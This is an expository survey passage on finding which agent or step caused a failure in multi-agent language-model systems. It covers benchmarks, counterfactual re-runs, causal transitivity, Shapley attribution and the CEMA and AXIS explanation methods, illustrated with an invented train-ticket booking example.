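Results on Who&When have improved a lot since 2025. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through handoffs between agents and through distinctive details, such as numbers, that recur in different steps. A language model then reads mainly the steps that this search links to the result, plus a brief overview of the whole run. Luo and colleagues re-ran ten earlier methods for comparison, and their own had the highest overall accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure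 with each model they tried. Their tests included LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps.

| Test and method | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025, best of three methods for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026, CoLFA with three different models | 65–70% | 45–47% |
| LongRCA, 2026, CoLFA with two different models | 52% | 22–24% |

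The improvement on Who&When is a little smaller than it looks. In the 2026 tests, the model always had the correct answer to the agents' task, while the 2025 figures are averages of runs with and without it. Someone explaining an outcome to a user often has no correct answer to compare with.

Naming the agent at fault is much easier than naming the step. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, the entire log in one prompt. On the 58 runs from a hand-built system, it named the right agent 62% of the time and the right step 3% of the time. Those runs average about 52 steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that they average only 5.7 agents. The agent is therefore also easier to guess. The paper found a similar gap with GPT-4o and concludes that a model often blames the right agent for the wrong reason.

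In the ticket run, the difference between identifying the agent and identifying the message hardly matters, because the calendar agent acted only twice. If it had acted 20 times, a traveller told only that "the calendar agent made a mistake" would not know which message to look at.

Some reported scores are much higher. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) describes a method that links the events in a log by order, messages and shared data, traces back from the point where an error appears, and ranks the earlier events as possible causes. The method ranked the right event first in 94.9% of 550 cases, against 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the log. But all 550 were artificial runs of 8 to 15 steps, each with one planted fault, and 60% of the faults were at the second or third step. A version that considered only an event's position still scored 87.3%. Wang replies that early decisions also shape what follows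 in deployed systems, which is reasonable, but faults in those systems are probably harder to guess from position alone.

Planted faults generally seem easier to identify. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 runs into which researchers injected an error (*CatchBench*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

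High scores can also come from patterns in the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it covered, a predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1, an older model. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of customer-service runs, it matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Rules that ignore content do less well on Who&When. On its automatically generated systems, the best such rule scores 16%, while the best published method the paper cites scores 52%, so that method must be using some of the content.

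### Why a "decisive error" is not the same as a cause

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error counterfactually. A mistake at step t of a failed run τ is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that mistake corrected. Formally, Z(τ) = 1 but Z(τ′) = 0, where Z = 1 means failure and τ′ is the corrected run. The labels come from people who read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, without actually correcting the step and letting the agents continue.

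Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier study of multi-agent failures that classed poor checking of results as a type of failure, although it was also frequent in successful runs. A reader who finds a skipped check in a failed run may blame it even if the run would have failed anyway.

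Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check how often a decisive step exists. In simulated airline and retail tasks with a known correct result, they looked for the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce that result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs had such a step. In the others, the task was still possible when the agent gave up, and by convention the point where it gave up is labelled as the decisive step. When they counted only failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step did little better than chance. Their test is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' definition, since a mistake can ruin a run without making success impossible, but their results show how much a label can depend on the labeller's rule.

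Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that the steps after a correction adjust "to ensure correctness", whereas the but-for test depends on what the actual agents would have done next. Suppose a run contains two mistakes, each bad enough to ruin it. The agents would probably have made the second even without the first, so correcting the first would not have saved the run. The definition still counts the first mistake as decisive because it assumes that all later steps adjust to the correction.

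When correcting any one of several errors would have saved the run, the earliest is labeled as the cause. This is a sensible way to get one answer per run, but the other errors are causes too. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, even though the errors were planted.

Finally, a decisive error must be an agent's mistake in a failed run, and the ticket run didn't fail in that sense. Even if the price counted as a failure, only E3 would get the label. E5 is also a but-for cause of the price, but the preference agent made no mistake there, and the host's message isn't an agent's action. Labelling E3 would therefore support the claim that the calendar agent probably introduced the mistake when it read the message. Showing that this mistake added £95 to the price would take a re-run with the 11:00 deadline.

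## Answering "what if" by re-running the system

A re-run starts the system again from a recorded point, either unchanged or with one thing altered. To test the calendar agent's note, you can restore the booking assistant to the moment just after E3, change the note and let the other agents carry on. A single attempt proves little, because agents built on language models can behave differently from the same starting point. The full procedure has six steps:

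1. Choose the event to test, here the note "arrive by 10:00".
2. Decide what, if anything, replaces it.
3. Restore everything else as it stood at that point, including the traveller's request, the 11:00 start and the host's message. A replayable log makes this possible.
4. Let the agents continue until they buy a ticket or stop.
5. Repeat many times from the same point.
6. Do the same number of re-runs from that point with nothing altered, and compare the results.

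Suppose that the assistant buys the £140 ticket in 90 of 100 unchanged re-runs, but in only 5 of 100 re-runs without the note. (These figures are invented.) The difference is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100)

or about 0.78 to 0.92. With five re-runs on each side instead of 100, the margin of error would be about 0.3 rather than 0.07.

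The counts are not exactly 100 and 0 because the later agents also vary between runs. In ten of the unchanged re-runs, the search agent might have checked the calendar itself and kept the £45 train. In five of the re-runs without the note, it might have read the host's message and set the same deadline. You also need to record how the other 95 runs without the note ended. The claim "without the note, you would have paid £45" holds only if nearly all of them ended with the £45 train, rather than a question to the traveller or no ticket.

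It is tempting to skip the unchanged re-runs, since the original run has already shown what happens with the note. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show why that is a mistake. They took 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and asked 13 language models to correct each one by replacing a single action. The original agent then continued five times from the corrected step, and five times from the same step with its own action left in place. The score was

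effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

When the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a worthless correction would have appeared to cause those successes. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Some corrections did harm. In one run, a model changed the amount of a refund and all five attempts failed, although three of the five unchanged attempts had succeeded.

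Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work without addressing the earliest cause of a failure. Making the assistant ask for approval above £100 would also prevent many £140 purchases, but the traveller wouldn't learn from it where the 10:00 deadline came from.

Where the re-runs start also affects what they measure. If the unchanged re-runs begin before E3, the calendar agent reads the host's message again and may not write the note. These re-runs measure how often the assistant makes this mistake, which is useful to someone who will book with it again, but they don't isolate the note's effect on the price.

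Testing one event this way takes 200 re-runs, and testing all seven takes 1,400. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes using a small model to choose which events to test first. The model is trained on the results of earlier re-runs and ranks the events in a new log by their likely effect, without calling a language model. A high rank isn't evidence that an event caused the outcome.

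### Deleting the event or replacing it

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) covers methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event before re-running the agent. Deletion is the simplest. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of document-searching agents, the researchers remove one of the ten documents an agent saw at one step, then replay the run from that step, keeping everything earlier the same. Deletion works well here because the agent still receives an ordinary list, with nine documents instead of ten.

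Deleting the note leaves the shared plan without an arrival time, so the result depends partly on how the search agent handles the missing time. Changing the note to "arrive by 11:00" avoids this problem and is closer to what the traveller wants to know.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to change the history an agent sees, each of which tests a different explanation.

| Change | In the ticket run | What it tests |
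|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | The note reads "arrive by 11:00" | Whether the wrong time raised the price |
| Keep the text but change its source | "Arrive by 10:00" appears to come from the traveller | Whether the search agent treats another agent's note differently from a user's instruction |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | The note reads "calendar was read" | Whether the content mattered, or just the presence of a note |
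| Insert an error | "Arrive by 10:00" appears in a booking with no coffee | Whether the same note would mislead the assistant elsewhere |

Changing the apparent source of a claim can greatly affect how a model responds to it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the source. A re-run that changes both the wording of a note and its apparent author therefore can't show which of the two mattered.

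A replacement can also contain a hint. Canale and Soulis discarded free text, such as the stated reason for a refund, from the proposed corrections so that the correcting model couldn't pass advice to the agent. If the new note read "arrive by 11:00, the £45 train is fine", the re-run would test the advice as well as the deadline.

### The smallest change or the most plausible

The £45 train arrives at 10:40, so the smallest change to the deadline that would allow it is from 10:00 to 10:40. But hardly anyone would set a 10:40 deadline for an 11:00 meeting. Changing the deadline to 11:00 is a larger change but much more plausible.

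Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, review what makes an alternative useful when an agent acts over time. A useful alternative should be close to what happened, realistic and within the person's power to bring about. They argue that closeness has to include time, because two situations can look alike and still be many steps apart. They also note that an alternative can change an agent's goal or priorities instead of a fact. For the ticket, that might be "if the assistant had put price above your departure rule". That change alone would have allowed the £95 train and saved £45.

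*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned better from the closest alternatives than from plausible ones. They were doing an abstract task, where people have little everyday knowledge to judge what is plausible. But travellers know how people plan for meetings, so 11:00 seems the better choice for the ticket. It is also a deadline the traveller can ask for next time.

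### This run or runs like it

The invented figures show what the assistant usually does in this situation, but the traveller asked about one purchase. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that gets closer to explaining a single run. A language model uses random numbers to help choose each piece of text. The method edits the user's request and generates the agent's actions again with the same random numbers, so that new randomness in the model doesn't affect the result. It still has to infer randomness in the outside world, such as a website timing out, from the log.

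Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with models that a company hosts. The explainer then has to rely on how often each outcome occurs across repeated runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step, lets the agent continue with its normal variation, and reports the shift in outcomes with confidence intervals. Its tests used only artificial causal models with known answers. An explanation based only on frequencies should say that the assistant "would probably have bought the £45 train", because another run could have gone differently.

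### The live system or a simulator

A live re-run uses the real models, timetable website and payment service. A simulator replaces some or all of them with stand-in software. Canale and Soulis kept real language models but simulated the shop, so agents could issue refunds and send emails without consequences. Before changing anything, their software replayed each run up to the chosen step and checked that every observation matched the original exactly. A similar mixture would suit the booking assistant, with the real agents, a stored timetable and a dummy payment tool.

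A good simulator makes it easy to try many alternatives. Two methods for explaining what self-driving cars do, CEMA and AXIS, depend on this. CEMA varies what the other vehicles do and looks for patterns, while AXIS has a language model choose what to change.

### How people choose among causes

CEMA draws on the counterfactual effect size model, a theory of how people pick one cause from many. If lightning sets a dry forest on fire, people name the lightning as the cause, even though the fire also needed oxygen. According to the model, which Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, people imagine other ways events could have gone and judge how strongly each candidate cause affects the outcome across them.

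The imagined alternatives are a compromise between what happened and what was likely. The chance of imagining that a variable X has the value x is

SP(X = x) = s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if X really had that value and 0 if it didn't, Pr(x) is how likely the value was beforehand, and s sets how closely the imagination sticks to the facts. A value of s = 0.73 best fitted the new experiments in the paper.

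The supplementary information to the paper gives the general formula for the strength of a cause C of an outcome E:

strength = average of (ΔE/ΔC) × σ_C/σ_E

For each imagined world, you change C and divide the resulting change in E by the change in C. You then average over all the worlds and multiply by σ_C/σ_E, the ratio of the standard deviations, which measure how much C and E vary. If nothing else influences both C and E, and E doesn't influence C, the result equals the ordinary correlation between them.

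In the ticket run, the price is £140 only if the calendar agent writes its note and the departure rule applies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent turns a remark like the host's into a deadline 10% of the time and that the rule independently applies to 90% of bookings. With s = 0.73, the note appears in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 75.7% of the imagined worlds, and the rule applies in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.90 = 97.3%.

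| Cause | Average effect on whether the price is £140 | σ_C/σ_E | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note | 0.973 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The departure rule | 0.757 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The note and the rule are both but-for causes of the price, but the model ranks the note well above the rule because it was unusual and the rule was routine. The ranking depends on the question. If the traveller asks why the assistant dropped the £95 train, the rule scores 1 and the note scores 0, because that decision depended only on the rule.

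Quillien and Lucas found that the model fitted people's judgements well in nine earlier studies, including one on how far each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused his victory. Unlike most theories, it also predicted that people give more weight to the unlikely event when an outcome needs two events, but to the likely one when either would have been enough. A rival model based on whether a cause was necessary and sufficient also fitted the earlier data well, and it took new experiments to distinguish the two. The theory describes what people naturally call the cause, which may not be what a particular reader needs to know.

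### CEMA: simulating many alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the idea to self-driving cars. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right. The car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA answers in three stages:

1. It rolls the scene back to a point before the lane change.
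2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could continue. The other vehicles' destinations and routes vary according to how likely each one seemed.
3. It compares the simulations in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't.

To explain the car's purpose, CEMA compares its average results, such as travel time and collisions, between the two groups. In this scenario the largest difference is in travel time, so the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. To explain the role of the other vehicles, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us" to predict whether the lane change happens. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as the main causes, and a program with fixed grammar rules turns them into a sentence.

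The method follows Quillien and Lucas's idea but not their formula. Regression weights show which features correlate with the lane change, and some of those features describe what happens after it begins. If another driver brakes because the car changed lanes, the braking could look like a cause of the lane change.

Even so, CEMA's causes agreed with experts' explanations in the four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. It still found the main causes with 20 vehicles in the lane-change scenario, and with far fewer than 100 simulations. The researchers translated the passengers' questions into code by hand, so the tests didn't cover working out what a passenger meant.

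They also ran two surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 54 people explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. The explanations for each scenario were drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 best by humans. CEMA's averaged about 3.3, and the human explanations scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant.

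People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more (by 0.11 points) than those who answered beforehand. The first group had read explanations from both sources, so the difference doesn't measure CEMA's effect alone. More trust is an improvement only if the cars deserve it, and the surveys didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the car's behaviour.

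### AXIS: letting a language model ask the questions

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, introduce AXIS, in which a language model decides what to simulate:

1. Software describes the scene in text and gives it to the model with the user's question.
2. The model chooses a query. "Remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene, "what if" makes a vehicle do something else at a given time, "add" puts in a new vehicle, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing.
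3. The simulator runs the scene with that change.
4. The model reads the result and writes a provisional explanation.
5. The loop continues for up to ten rounds, or until the model decides it knows enough. The model then writes a final explanation using everything it has seen.

In an example like the one above, the model removes vehicle 1, and the car stays in its lane. It then simulates the car staying in its lane with vehicle 1 present, and the drive is slower and less safe. These results support the explanation that the car changed lanes to avoid being held up by vehicle 1.

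Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios had ordinary traffic, two had a vehicle behaving irrationally and three had vehicles hidden from view. Five language models, all from 2024 or 2025, explained each scenario with AXIS and without the simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, took the place of a reader. It scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's, and used the explanation to predict where the vehicle was heading and what it would do next.

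| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Destination predicted, alone → with AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

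Correctness rose for all five models, but part of the rise probably comes from how the researchers chose the explanations. AXIS ran for about five rounds on average, and they reported the round that Claude had scored highest on correctness and preference combined. The model working alone apparently had one attempt. Taking the best of several attempts raises the average score even if the simulator adds nothing.

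The prediction results are fairer evidence because, according to a 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers didn't use them to choose the round. But the results are mixed and the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with about 22 questions per model. If that is the number, GPT-4.1's improvement on destinations is three more correct answers. Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of destinations and 53% of next actions.

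The larger weakness is that no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues read Claude's reasoning and found that Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might well consider clutter. AXIS may be better or worse for people than these scores suggest.

AXIS also depends on the model choosing the right simulations to run. When a vehicle drove irrationally, the models mostly ignored this and never simulated a vehicle breaking the rules. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed them or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. A similar tool for the booking assistant might remove the budget check and the departure rule, but never test what would have happened if "coffee at 10:00" were not a deadline.

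It would also need more than the one simulator run per query that AXIS uses when the later agents are language models, because their behavior varies from run to run.

### How re-runs go wrong

A simulator may not be able to respond to a request that the agents never made in the original run. With an 11:00 deadline, the search agent might request all trains arriving by 11:00. A stored copy of the original timetable results may lack some of those trains, and the live website may now show different fares. The re-run could then give a wrong result even if the agents behave as they would have on the day.

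Failures in restoring the original state can be harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then continued from the saved copies with a fixed script instead of a language model. Runs continued from the same state all matched each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, as would checking only the final outcome, which was the same every time. For the booking assistant, it would be safer to compare the restored run with the original log event by event.

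Some alternatives combine things that could never have occurred together. Suppose you restore the ticket run after E4 and change the note to "arrive by 11:00". The search agent has already dropped the £45 train because of the old deadline, so the agents have the correct deadline but a list without that train. The assistant would probably still buy the £140 ticket, and you might wrongly conclude that the deadline made no difference. To measure the deadline's full effect, you have to make the change before E4, so that the search runs again.

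If the provider has updated the model since the booking, both sets of re-runs describe the new model. Comparing them still shows how the note affects the assistant today, but the effect may have been different at the time of the booking. If only 20 of 100 unchanged re-runs end in a £140 ticket, either the system has changed or the original purchase was unusual. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, re-runs can't show which, and whoever writes the explanation should say that the test used a newer version.

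Live re-runs can also do real damage. Without a dummy payment tool, the 100 unchanged re-runs in the invented example would buy 90 tickets for a total of £12,600. The assistant may also be able to send messages and edit the calendar. If the search agent tends to check unclear times with people, the host could receive dozens of emails asking whether coffee is at 10:00.

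## Explaining outcomes that took several steps and several agents

Even if re-runs confirm that the calendar agent's note raised the price, the traveller still needs to know how a remark about coffee led to a £140 ticket. The obvious explanation, which follows the log from one event to the next and joins the events with "because", can be false even when every link is true.

### When causation doesn't carry along a chain

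Suppose the search agent gets its fares from a main price feed and has a backup. One morning the main feed breaks, so the search agent switches to the backup, which supplies the correct fares. The assistant buys the £140 ticket as before.

The fault is a but-for cause of the switch to the backup feed, because the search agent would otherwise have stayed with the main feed. The switch is in turn a but-for cause of the purchase, because with the main feed down, the assistant needed the backup's fares to buy a ticket. But the fault did not cause the purchase, because a working main feed would have supplied the same fares and the assistant would have bought the same ticket. Telling the user that "a faulty price feed led to your £140 ticket" is therefore misleading, even though the log supports both steps.

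Hitchcock (2001) argues in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* that causation isn't transitive, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. He uses an example from a draft by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. It was both a threat and a warning, and the two effects on the hiker's survival cancelled out. The broken feed similarly removed one source of fares and brought in another.

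An event can also cause a later step without causing the final outcome, if it changes only how that outcome happens. In another case that Hitchcock discusses, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist, who then sets off a bomb with his left hand. The bite explains which hand he used but not why the bomb exploded. Similarly, if the bank declined a traveller's usual card and a booking assistant's buying agent paid with another one, the declined payment would explain which card was used but not why the booking was made.

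Some philosophers defend transitivity. David Lewis defined causation so that any chain of but-for links counts, partly to handle cases with backups. Hitchcock instead holds the backup fixed, as the earlier definition of an actual cause did with the sixth agent. By that test, the calendar agent's note counts as a cause, but the broken feed does not, because the assistant would have bought the same ticket if the main feed had worked and the backup had still supplied the fares.

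*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) reports Hall's view that there are two kinds of causation. Production, in which one event brings about the next, is transitive, but dependence, in which the second event would not have happened without the first, is not. That may be why "led to" sounds acceptable for the broken feed, which did start a series of events that ended in a purchase. But a traveller who asks about the price will probably take "led to" to mean that a working feed would have made the ticket cheaper, which is false.

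### When it does carry

Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when it is safe to join two links. Suppose that X₁ is a but-for cause of X₂, and X₂ is a but-for cause of X₃. Then X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ if both of these conditions hold:

- For every value X₂ could have taken, some value of X₁ would have produced it.
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃, so X₁ cannot influence X₃ in any other way.

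| Chain | Could changing X₁ produce every alternative to X₂? | Does all of X₁'s influence pass through X₂? | Did X₁ cause X₃? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note says 10:00 → search agent drops the £45 train → price is £140 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main feed fails → backup supplies the fares → assistant buys the ticket | Yes | No, because a working main feed supplies fares itself | No |
| Bank declines one card → agent pays with another → assistant buys the ticket | No, because the agent pays either way | Yes | No |

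The top row assumes that no later agent reads the deadline. If the buying agent also checked the deadline, the note would have a second way to influence the price. The note might still be a cause, since these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Halpern also gives a necessary and sufficient condition. There must be alternative values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′, with x₃′ different from what actually happened, such that setting X₁ to x₁′ gives X₂ = x₂′, and setting X₁ to x₁′ and X₂ to x₂′ gives X₃ = x₃′. In practice, this means telling one alternative story from start to finish, because checking each link separately would not show whether the final outcome changes. With an 11:00 deadline, the search agent keeps the £45 train and the traveller pays £45, but with a working feed, the backup stays off and the traveller still pays £140.

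Halpern suggests that people expect causation to carry along chains (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) because it usually does in everyday life, though the evidence for this is mainly introspection and an informal poll of colleagues. Causation probably carries along chains less often in software agents, because builders add retries and backups to keep faults from reaching the user. An explainer that only followed the links would present some faults as causes of success, such as the tool faults that Chaduvula and colleagues' airline agent apparently recovered from.

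### When causes combine

An outcome can also depend on more than one chain of events. The ticket price, for example, depended on both the calendar agent's note (E3) and the preference agent's use of the departure rule (E5).

| | Without E5 | With E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without E3 | £45 | £45 |
| With E3 | £95 | £140 |

E3 and E5 together added £95 to the cheapest fare. Removing only E3 from the actual run saves £95, and removing only E5 saves £45. Both figures are correct, but they add up to £140, so a traveller who saw them side by side might conclude that fixing both problems would have made the ticket free. Adding only E3 to a run with neither event costs £50, and adding only E5 costs nothing, which leaves £45 of the £95 unexplained.

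That £45 arises only when both events happen. The departure rule is harmless with an 11:00 deadline, because the assistant buys the £45 train anyway. With a 10:00 deadline, the £95 train is the cheapest left, and the rule removes it.

The Shapley value, the method of division behind SHAP, gives one way to share out the £95. It adds the events in every possible order and averages what each event contributes when it arrives. With two events there are only two orders:

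- E3: ½ × (£95 − £45) + ½ × (£140 − £45) = £72.50
- E5: ½ × (£45 − £45) + ½ × (£140 − £95) = £22.50

The shares add up to £95. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list four properties that make the Shapley division fair when it is applied to agents. The shares add up to the total, an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and each share depends only on what the agent adds and never falls when that amount rises. No other method has all four. The objection that most combinations of events could never occur in a run doesn't apply to E3 and E5, because all four combinations in the table could happen.

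But the shares of £72.50 and £22.50 are of little use to the traveller. No change to the run would have saved either amount, because the only fares are £45, £95 and £140. The shares also depend on which events the explainer lists. If it adds the host's message, without which the calendar agent would not have written the note, the division becomes £40 for the message, £40 for the note and £15 for the departure rule. The rule's share falls by a third, although the run is the same.

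It would be more useful to tell the traveller that correcting the deadline would have saved £95, and that deleting the departure rule would have saved £45, but only if the deadline had stayed wrong. This is longer than giving two shares, but both statements describe trains the traveller could have caught.

### How quickly the tests multiply

Re-runs that change one event at a time can miss events whose effect shows only when they are changed together, such as the two notes in the earlier example that each set a 10:00 deadline.

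| Events in the run | Single removals | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the ticket run) | 7 | 21 | 128 |
| 59 (the median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study) | 59 | 1,711 | about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |

At 100 re-runs per test, testing every pair in the longer run would take 171,100 re-runs, which is a lot of computing but possible. Testing every subset with a single re-run, at one re-run per second, would take about 18 billion years.

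An explainer can skip many of these tests. For example, if the lineage in the log shows that nothing from an event reached the purchase, there is little reason to test removing that event. But this works only if the lineage is complete.

Listing the routes from a cause to an outcome is no easier, since the number of routes can grow exponentially, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out. If two agents act in each of ten rounds, and each reads what both did in the round before, a route can pass through either agent in each round, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Most of them would mean nothing to a reader.

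### Dividing an effect between agents and their surroundings

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid listing routes by asking how much of an action's effect passes through the later choices of agents and how much through the world around them. They use a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. In one run, the treatment fails. The simulation estimates that it would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. To split that effect, they compare three versions of the run:

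1. In the actual run, the patient gets the original treatment at step 10 and the later treatments that followed. It fails, so the chance of success is 0.
2. The patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician then choose what they would have chosen after an override. The chance of success is about 37%.
3. The clinician overrides the AI, and everything else follows naturally. The chance of success is 82%.

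The rise from 0 to 37%, which is 45.6% of the effect, occurs through the agents' later choices. The other 54.4%, the rise from 37% to 82%, occurs through the patient's condition.

The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician, and assigns most of it to the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician could be expected to foresee how an override would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would react to it. A calculation that leaves out the AI's reactions would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

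The Shapley step is needed because agents' effects interact, as the note and the departure rule did. In a test of 8,728 alternative actions, all with large effects, the separate effects of the AI and the clinician did not add up to their joint effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95%.

A second experiment shows why these scores can't replace an account of what happened. A language model acting as a planner told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one of those agents pick up a different object, and the planner responded by sending that agent to a different place. The method gave the planner a score of zero because its instructions affected the world only through the agent that carried them out.

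The same rule would give an odd result for the ticket. If the note had set the deadline at 11:00, the search agent would have kept the £45 train and the buying agent would have bought it, saving £95. The rule would credit the buying agent with the whole saving and the search agent with none, because only the buying agent's payment directly determines the price. That may be a reasonable way to measure which agent acted on the world, but it wouldn't tell a traveller why the assistant dropped the £45 train.

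The method also needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, and the researchers concede that its assumptions about chance are often wrong in practice. They tested it in simulations with few agents and at most a few dozen steps, and did not test it on readers.

### Grouping steps into larger units

Explaining stages instead of single events also makes a long run more manageable. Dividing 59 actions into six stages leaves six stages to remove one at a time, 15 pairs to remove together, and 64 subsets in all, which is few enough to test every one.

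Grouping steps can also remove some false causes. If the explainer treats the broken feed and the backup as one stage, "the search agent fetched the fares", the result is the same whether or not the feed breaks. The explanation of the price then correctly leaves out the fault, though an engineer who maintains the feed would still want to see it.

The choice of boundaries between stages affects what a test can show, however. In the ticket run, E2 correctly read the 11:00 start and E3 replaced it with 10:00. If the two were grouped as "the calendar agent worked out your arrival time", removing that stage would leave the search agent with no deadline, which doesn't test the misreading. A sensible compromise is to test stages first and then split up those that affect the outcome, though this could still miss a stage in which two mistakes cancel out.

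CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues' method for explaining self-driving cars, divides each simulated scene into time slices and describes each slice with features such as average acceleration. It then ranks the causes separately in each slice, because another vehicle's behaviour may matter at one moment and not at the next. This suits driving, where everything happens on one road. Grouping by time is less useful for a booking assistant, since two agents can work on unrelated tasks at the same time.

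It may be better to group agents' actions by purpose. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that uses an agent's observed actions to estimate the probability that it will go on to fulfil a particular aim, and treats that probability as the strength of the agent's intention. The method can then explain a series of driving actions in one sentence, such as that the car stopped because it had a strong intention to avoid collisions.

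Montese notes that the probability this measure gives may be high either because the agent is pursuing the aim or because the aim is easy to achieve. If nearly every train arrived before 10:00, almost any booking would look like an attempt to be on time for coffee. Montese is working on a separate measure of what the agent could achieve if it tried. Existing methods of this kind also mostly assume a single goal or the most likely ones from a list, while the booking assistant had to weigh the price, the arrival time and the departure rule. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations of purpose are always possible for agents that contain language models.

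### Explaining a step by what it makes possible

Some steps make sense only because of what comes later. Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. In the 240 explanations, references to time were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. People often mentioned a future action that depended on the current one, for example by saying that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers.

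In what psychologists call an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day. Psychologists usually use "distal" for a remote cause in the past, but Madumal and colleagues use it for the future action that the current action enables.

The software builds an explanation from three parts. A hand-drawn causal graph supplies the agent's goal, a simple decision tree that imitates the agent supplies the immediate reason, and a neural network predicts the future action. For example, an explanation might be that the agent is training a marine because it has too few units, that this will enable it to attack, and that its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

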